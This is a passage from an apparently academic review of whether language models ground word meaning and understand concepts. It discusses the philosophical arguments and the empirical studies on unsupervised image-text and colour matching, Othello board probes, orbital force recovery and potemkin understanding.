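The prediction about catapults now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. But the claim about meaning doesn't depend on the islanders detecting the octopus. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the islanders may never notice the change, and "coconut" still seems to mean nothing to the octopus.

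The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that physics reveals only the structure of the world, meaning how things are related and not what they are. Newman replied that structure alone would tell us almost nothing, because any collection of the right size can have any structure. Suppose a model gives six distances between dog, wolf, cat and trout. We could label four coins with these words and define the "distance" between two coins as the distance the model gives between their labels. The coins would then have exactly the model's structure. If structure alone determined meaning, the words could refer to the coins just as well as to the animals.

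This works only because we were free to invent the relation between the coins. If "distance" has to mean how far apart the coins lie on a table, or how alike two animals look, then any four things may or may not fit the structure. We can therefore learn something substantial about the world from structure, provided at least one relation gets its meaning from outside that structure.

### Meaning through relations to other words

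Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning doesn't have to start with a connection to things. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they think a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived a prime number or a quark, and people know about them mostly through such relations, which a model can learn from text. The argument is persuasive for "prime number" but less so for "red", which most people learn by seeing red things.

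Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether a being that has never had any senses could think. He imagines a "pure thinker", without even mental images, that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. This doesn't seem contradictory, so he looks for a hidden reason why it might be impossible. One possible reason is that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. He thinks the evidence supports this for some concepts, but not for abstract ones such as "two".

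A pure thinker could also wonder whether anything else exists, or suppose that the world contains quantities that obey certain laws. It couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", and perhaps not space as people perceive it. Chalmers therefore calls such beings largely "structuralist" thinkers. If they could also exchange text with people, they could learn about particular things, such as Barack Obama, from what people write.

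The supposition about quantities and laws looks like the kind of claim that Newman considered nearly empty. Chalmers has a possible reply, because he counts "cause" and "law" among the concepts that don't require senses, and nobody can create a causal relation between coins just by labelling them. But this reply works only if the thinker has the concept of a cause, and a critic could object that a system trained on text has only the relations between the word "cause" and other words. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses doesn't by itself show that language models can't think.

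The computer scientist Anders Søgaard replied to the octopus argument more directly in 2023. He argued that a system can probably learn what words refer to from text alone, because concepts occur together in similar patterns across languages and modalities. He thinks these patterns are similar because they all reflect the same world. On this view, an octopus that also knew the islands by sight could match the patterns among words to the patterns among things it had seen, and so work out which word refers to coconuts. Researchers can test whether the patterns are similar enough for this to work.

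### Reference through history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that reference doesn't depend on structure in this way. In their main example, Luke has read just one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this, so when Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. If words referred to whatever best fits a speaker's beliefs, Luke would be saying something true about Gödel. He refers to Peano because the word reached him through a chain of uses that goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't refer to Peano or anyone else, because no such chain would connect their marks to a person.

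Mandelkern and Linzen take two further cases from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Many English speakers can't tell elms from beeches, and know only that both are trees. The two words have practically the same relations to everything else these speakers know, yet "elm" still refers to elms when they use it, partly because they defer to experts. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth, where a liquid with a different chemical composition looks and behaves exactly like water. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, the word "water" had the same relations to other words in both places but referred to different liquids.

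The text that trains a language model has a history of this kind, so the model's words might refer even if the model cannot find out what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, a question they leave open. A speaker might need to intend, at least implicitly, to use words as others do, and it is unclear whether a language model can. They compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary person who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. They suspect most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano.

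Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that meaningful text can come even from n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word using counts of which words followed the previous few. If they are right, producing meaningful text is little evidence that a system understands anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on causal history. They distinguish five things researchers call grounding, and argue that the one that matters here is reference, the connection between a representation and something in the world. Harnad's proposal falls short by this standard, because linking a word to a sensory record only links one representation to another, and something still has to connect that record to a horse. They believe that some language models have the right causal history, particularly those tuned on people's judgements of their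 answers. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow for reference in limited domains without this tuning. They argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

### When only one matching fits

For Søgaard's proposal to work, two maps must fit together in only one way. In the simplified word counts for months described earlier, January, April, July and October lie at the corners of a square. Suppose a vision model places photographs of the four months at the corners of an identical square, but without labels. Of the 24 ways to assign the months to the corners, 8 keep the distances the same, because January can go to any of the four corners, July must go to the opposite one, April can take either of the remaining two, and October gets the last. The distances therefore can't show whether "January"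 goes with the photographs from January or those from July.

The first four animals in model P are dog at 0, wolf at 1, cat at 3 and trout at 7. The six distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, all different. In an unlabelled copy, the two points 1 apart must be dog and wolf, and the two points 2 apart must be wolf and cat. Wolf is the point in both pairs, which also identifies dog and cat. The remaining point is trout, so only one of the 24 possible matchings of names to points preserves the distances.

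Lack of symmetry isn't enough, though. Model Q places dog at 0, cat at 1, wolf at 4 and trout at 6, and its six distances also all differ. Since no matching between P and Q is perfect, one looks for the matching π with the smallest total mismatch:

$$\sum_{i<j}\big(d_P(i,j) - d_Q(\pi(i),\pi(j))\big)^2$$

The correct matching has a mismatch of 32, but a matching that pairs P's wolf with Q's cat and P's cat with Q's wolf has the smallest mismatch, 8. A structure therefore identifies the right matching only if it has no symmetry and both sides share it closely enough. Vision and language models agree mainly on the broad arrangement, which might be enough to match animals with animals but not to tell which animal is which.

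### Matching images to words without pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with ten categories, such as airplanes, cats and dogs. They averaged a vision model's vectors for the photographs in each category and a text encoder's vectors for several phrases that name it. They then searched the 3,628,800 possible matchings for the best one. With the vision model DINOv2, they matched 80 per cent of the categories correctly on one collection of photographs and all of them on another. A random matching gets 10 per cent right on average.

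A nearly optimal matching can still be mostly wrong. In one test with ten categories, the best matching was entirely correct, while those found by a standard approximate method were on average 38 per cent correct.

For larger sets, Schnaus and his co-authors used the correct pairing to choose categories that the vision and text models arrange similarly. Matching was accurate for many of these sets with fewer than 40 categories, and worse for larger ones. This shows that large matchable sets exist, but selecting them this way requires already knowing the correct pairing. The main ten-category tests also relied on photographs that people had sorted. When the researchers used automatic clusters instead, the best combination of models labelled 51 per cent of the photographs correctly.

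In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus and colleagues matched individual pictures and captions using a map fitted on pictures and captions that had no pairs in common. Their procedure builds on Dar's method for text encoders, which matches clusters first and then refines a rotation.

The error measure is the share of candidates that end up closer to an item than its true partner does. It would be 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for a random one. It averaged 0.154 over 21 combinations of vision and language models, so about 154 of 1,000 captions would rank ahead of the right one. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million image–text pairs, the number would be less than one. The map mostly captures the type of scene and the broad kinds of object in it. The same method made almost no errors between pairs of text encoders.

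Still, the result is far better than chance, and in a comparison on one pair of models, most existing methods needed 100 to 500 known pairs to do as well. The method also worked when the pictures and captions came from different collections, though the average error rose to 0.236. However, the captions describe visible scenes, which most text doesn't. The similarity scores that predict whether the match will succeed also require correct pairs, so nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to match.

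Balestriero and LeCun applied the same method to their own text encoder in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They also tested whether the map could classify new photographs by matching each one to the closest category name.

| Text encoder matched with DINOv2 | Share of captions closer than the right one | CIFAR-10, right on the first guess | ImageNet-100, right within five guesses |
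|---|---|---|---|
| Balestriero and LeCun's, 109 million parameters | 0.018 | 86.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 83.4% | 47.6% |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts, 109 million | 0.287 | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.006 | 84.0% | 68.7% |

The best result in Schnaus's 2026 paper was 56 per cent on ImageNet-100, where five random guesses would succeed 5 per cent of the time. Qwen3-8B learned by next-token prediction too, so that kind of training doesn't rule out a good match. On a smaller collection, only encoders of Balestriero and LeCun's type did clearly better than chance. The largest of these encoders ranked the right caption first for 16 per cent of the test images, though results varied widely between runs.

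The symmetry problem also appears in their theory. If an encoder's vectors average to zero and have the same variance in every direction, both properties hold after any rotation, so they can't be used to find the rotation that aligns one encoder's space with another's. A method without paired examples has to rely on finer features of the distribution, such as where the vectors cluster.

The matching itself uses no pairs, but a captioning program that relies on CLIP wrote most of the encoder's training texts, so those texts already contained information about which words go with which images. This is true to a lesser degree of any description, because people usually look at a thing before they describe it.

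### Matching colours between people and models

Colours are a demanding test because hues form a ring, as months do. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita and colleagues (2023) used similarity ratings for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings. An algorithm then matched the colours using the ratings but not the labels.

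| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation of the ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| Distances in LAB, a standard model of colour perception | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Distances in RGB, the amounts of red, green and blue | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get 1.1 per cent right. LAB had a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but fewer correct matches, so many individual items can be mismatched even when the correlation is around 0.7. GPT-3.5 often erred by matching a colour to a similar one.

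GPT-4's result, though impressive, is weak evidence that text alone determines which colour a word names. The researchers gave the models codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour instead of words, so the models had more to work with than a word's relations to other words. GPT-4's training also included images. The ratings are answers to questions, so they don't directly show how the model represents colours internally.

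The colour-blind participants refer to red when they say "red", even though their ratings could hardly be matched with those of other people. This is a problem for the view that a word's reference depends on a shared structure.

### What a successful match would settle

Matching without pairs is close to the codebreaking that Harnad considered possible. The vision model serves as the codebreaker's first language, and the tests suggest that text contains enough structure to work out broad categories. The tests don't solve his harder problem of learning a first language from symbols alone, because something still has to connect the vision model's vectors to actual horses. Harnad would presumably say a camera could make that connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask for more, because they think a match between two sets of vectors only links representations to each other.

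A good match is also evidence that text contains some information about what words refer to. It therefore supports Søgaard's reply to the octopus argument, although the results with pictures are still too coarse to identify most individual things. Under Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, however, the octopus would have to grasp what the islanders intend to communicate as well as learn which signal goes with coconuts.

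Newman's objection doesn't make these results trivial, because the vision model's distances are fixed before anyone tries to match them to the words. But the researchers chose to match the ten words with ten kinds of photograph. Finding the best matching between them doesn't rule out that ten other things, related in some other way, would fit the words equally well.

The other views depend less on the outcome. Piantadosi and Hill think a word can have meaning without any match to images, though a successful match would suggest that the word's relations to other words capture much of what people know about the thing. Chalmers could accept a perfect match for colours and still say that the model represents only where red lies among the colours. For Mandelkern and Linzen, a match is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Luke's beliefs about "Peano" best match Gödel, but he still refers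 to Peano when he uses the name. A description of water on Earth matches the liquid on Twin Earth equally well.

In all the picture tests, researchers computed the match using vectors they had extracted from trained models. The language model takes no part in the matching, and its answers stay the same whether or not anyone finds a match.

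## Whether models use the shared structure as understanding requires

Even a perfect match between representations wouldn't show whether a language model itself uses the structure it shares with others. Most accounts of understanding require that it does, but they disagree about what else is needed.

### Accounts of understanding

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) described the dispute as it stood around the release of ChatGPT. In Mitchell and Krakauer's view, people understand through concepts, which are highly compressed mental models of categories, situations and events that include knowledge of causes. Their example of compression is astronomy, where Ptolemy's circles upon circles gave way to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's law of gravity.

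Mitchell and Krakauer doubted that language models had such concepts, and warned that test scores could mislead. The model BERT came close to human performance on a test of choosing which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right statement. When they removed this cue, BERT's score fell to chance. Mitchell and Krakauer still left open whether a large enough store of correlations could serve in place of concepts, perhaps as a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

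In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) examine the model's internal mechanisms instead. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three kinds by the mechanism behind each.

| Kind of understanding | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge, in any language |
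| State of the world | The model connects features into facts and tracks changes | Michael Jordan is a basketball player |
| Principled | A compact circuit replaces a list of memorised cases | A network stops memorising its training examples and finds a rule that also covers new ones |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature was found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures and to text in several languages, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature affects what the model writes. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models also use crude shortcuts alongside such mechanisms, so they ask which mechanism handles a given task rather than whether language models understand in general.

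Some critics think no internal mechanism would be enough for understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer report the argument that understanding "tickle" means connecting the word to a sensation, which requires a body. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that understanding the world has to come before understanding language, so reading alone can't provide either. It also claims that current models lack a set of related concept representations, but this claim is hard to maintain after findings like the bridge feature. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Yildirim and Paul grant models "instrumental knowledge" (statistical connections that support useful predictions) but not grounded understanding.

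In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) take a position in between. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes and learning from experience, and argue that an agent with grounding but no body could have all four. Experiments on a model's internals can test accounts that depend on what the model represents and how it uses those representations, but they can't answer the argument about tickling.

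### The Othello network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover some fact from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, *a*, which is 1 if it is raining and 0 if it is not, and *b*, the temperature, and the later layers compute 3*b*. A probe can recover whether it is raining, yet changing *a* from 0 to 1 has no effect on the output. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it in the vectors, run the rest of the computation, and check whether the output changes.

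They also require that the same kind of probe fail on the raw input. Counts of neighbouring words already contain a rough map of the world, so a map inside a language model is not by itself evidence that the network computed it.

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The colour of the disc on a square therefore depends on the whole game so far.

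In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello, written as lists of squares. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before. The figure rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers left all games that began with one of the four opening moves out of the training data, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

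A two-layer probe recovered the board from the network's vectors with errors on as few as 1.7 per cent of squares. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong. Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this board:

1. They ran the network on part of a game and chose one square.
2. They adjusted the vector at the latest move until the probe reported a different colour on that square.
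3. They repeated the adjustment in the layers that followed, because later layers also draw on unedited information.
4. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

| Board after the edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Could arise in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not arise in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

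The impossible boards are the stricter test because no training game contained them. The network still produced moves that would be legal on those boards, which is hard to explain unless it computes moves from its representation of the board.

*Agentic Large Language Models* raises the worry that a two-layer probe could have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Li and colleagues' simpler linear probes had failed on at least a fifth of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that these probes failed because the network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right on up to 99.6 per cent of squares. Adding one vector per layer could then flip a disc, and errors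 fell from 2.72 to 0.10. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers used the wrong labels.

The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect a shortcut that works when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the moves in these late positions, so the network seems to have both a shortcut and a mechanism that uses the board, as Beckmann and Queloz would expect.

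Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama, Mistral and T5, and found highly similar board features in all of them. But representations with only moderate similarity scores can still work in much the same way. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies networks that learn several versions of the rules. The probe directions for the standard game and for one variant were only moderately similar, yet the standard probe could edit the variant's boards about as accurately.

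### Convergence and reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology test whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They used 16 chat-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Most results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

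The researchers gave the models 800 problems, 200 each on school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. For each problem, they recorded whether the answer was right and saved each layer's vector at the last token of the question. They then compared the models mainly by CKA.

| Problems or layers compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (solved by 0 to 4 of the 14 models) | 0.897 |
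| Easy problems (solved by 10 to 14) | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |

Models were more alike on the problems they mostly failed. The neighbour score showed the same pattern (0.645 on hard problems, 0.584 on easy ones), and so did CKA when the researchers added the two largest models. But the pattern was clear only in science and misconceptions. In everyday situations the gap was 0.007, and in mathematics it reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The evidence is against a general rule that models are most alike where they succeed, but it doesn't establish that they are generally most alike where they fail.

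The reported CKA was also higher where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). The difference is hard to interpret because the number of problems in each group varied, and CKA tends to rise with fewer items.

The drop after the "decision" is less informative than it looks. The researchers placed the decision at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly, but the model may settle on its answer at a different layer. The figure of 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.917 that they report for deep layers elsewhere in the paper. Every vector comes from before the first word of the answer, so the similarity scores don't cover reasoning that a model writes out.

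Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict one model's successes and applied it to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed 1.5 per cent of answers in one test and 5.5 per cent in another with more problems. They conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

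Even if the three-point margin is real, information about whether an answer will be right differs from the information needed to produce it. A student could lose track of how well an exam is going and still write the same answers. The Stanford swap experiment tested shared content more directly, and the borrowed vectors changed the models' answers.

The researchers compared only final answers, so the design doesn't support the subtitle's claim that models "disagree on reasoning". Two models might follow the same steps until one makes a mistake, or reach the same answer in different ways. The data do support the claim that similar representations don't guarantee similar success. Comparing reasoning would require matching the steps themselves, or editing an intermediate result in each model and checking whether both answers change in the same way.

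### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Mitchell and Krakauer use the step from Kepler to Newton as an example of understanding. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer makes that step. The model, which had 109 million parameters, was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

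The team then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

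The team applied the same idea to Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the transformer on 100 labelled examples, and tested whether it labelled other games by their boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same label and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not helped. The trained transformer was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, and its original task only required it to distinguish boards that allow different ones.

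This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result. Their edits show that the network uses its board to choose legal moves, while the labels test whether it relies on the board for a new task. The board is also useful for some other tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to tell which colour had more discs, the transformer that had learned Othello reached 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the one that had not.

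Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with orbits partly to how the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated tokens, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates and added noise during training, to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two, because for a short time step Δt,

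$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and GM measures the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun.

| Past positions available | How well linear probes recover forces (R²) | How well they recover the ellipse (R²) |
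|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given two positions represented Newton's forces almost exactly. One given a hundred represented Kepler's ellipse and predicted better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. These are probe results, so they don't establish which quantities the networks compute with. They also come only from planets orbiting the same sun. Still, the two networks learned from the same orbits, and the more accurate one was further from the underlying cause. This counts against the idea that better prediction must lead every network to the same model of the world.

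### Concepts defined correctly and applied wrongly

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can fail in ways no person would, which would make a good exam result misleading. The paper calls such cases potemkins, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

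In the main example from "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models", GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. The full test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, which seven models defined correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even when a model's definition was right, it failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked it to produce an example and 40 per cent of those that asked it to edit one. When asked to judge whether something was an example, the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

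Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example and then, separately, to judge it. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its example in about 32 per cent of cases. For o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, the figure was about 1.5 per cent. The researchers infer that models contain conflicting representations of one concept. But they tested only the models' answers, and a model might have a single good representation that it fails to use when writing. The claim that people wouldn't fail this way rests on examples, not on human scores.

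### The same failures in late 2026

Language models of late 2026 have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. A long proof uses the same definitions repeatedly, and misapplying one can invalidate the proof. So the claim that language models in general can define concepts but not apply them is no longer plausible, at least in mathematics. The potemkin scores come from models of 2024 and 2025, and the reasoning models among them already contradicted themselves far less than GPT-4o did. The proofs don't show how current models would do on rhyme schemes or psychological biases.

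The orbit result concerns a network trained only on planetary positions, so newer language models don't make it out of date. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the models mostly predicted the forces poorly. But the instructions didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise the law as well as apply it. The test is weak evidence about those models and even weaker evidence about later ones.

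Language models still have difficulty keeping track of a complicated, changing situation, and evidently this can be true even of a model that is excellent at proofs. The benchmark *PetriBench* (September 2026) tests reasoning about systems whose state changes over time. Several leading models reliably solved the easy tasks, but their accuracy fell as the tasks got harder, and they failed many medium and hard tasks even with stronger reasoning settings.

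New proofs don't affect the argument about tickling, because they don't give a model a body or sensations. They are stronger evidence of understanding on Beckmann and Queloz's account, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. But that account also requires a compact mechanism inside the model, and a proof alone doesn't show that the model has one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about accounts based on mental models, under which a system may still lack understanding if it doesn't have satisfactory internal representations.

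The proofs are close to neutral as evidence about convergence. A checked proof is correct however the model found it, and two models could prove the same theorem with different representations, just as two networks can draw the same skull with very different internals. Huh and colleagues predict that more capable models will be more alike. To test this on mathematics, researchers would have to compare the vectors of several strong models on the same problems, then move an intermediate result from one model to another and see whether the second can finish the proof. Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on the mathematics problems most of them solved, which weakly supports the prediction, but they tested much weaker models on 200 school problems.
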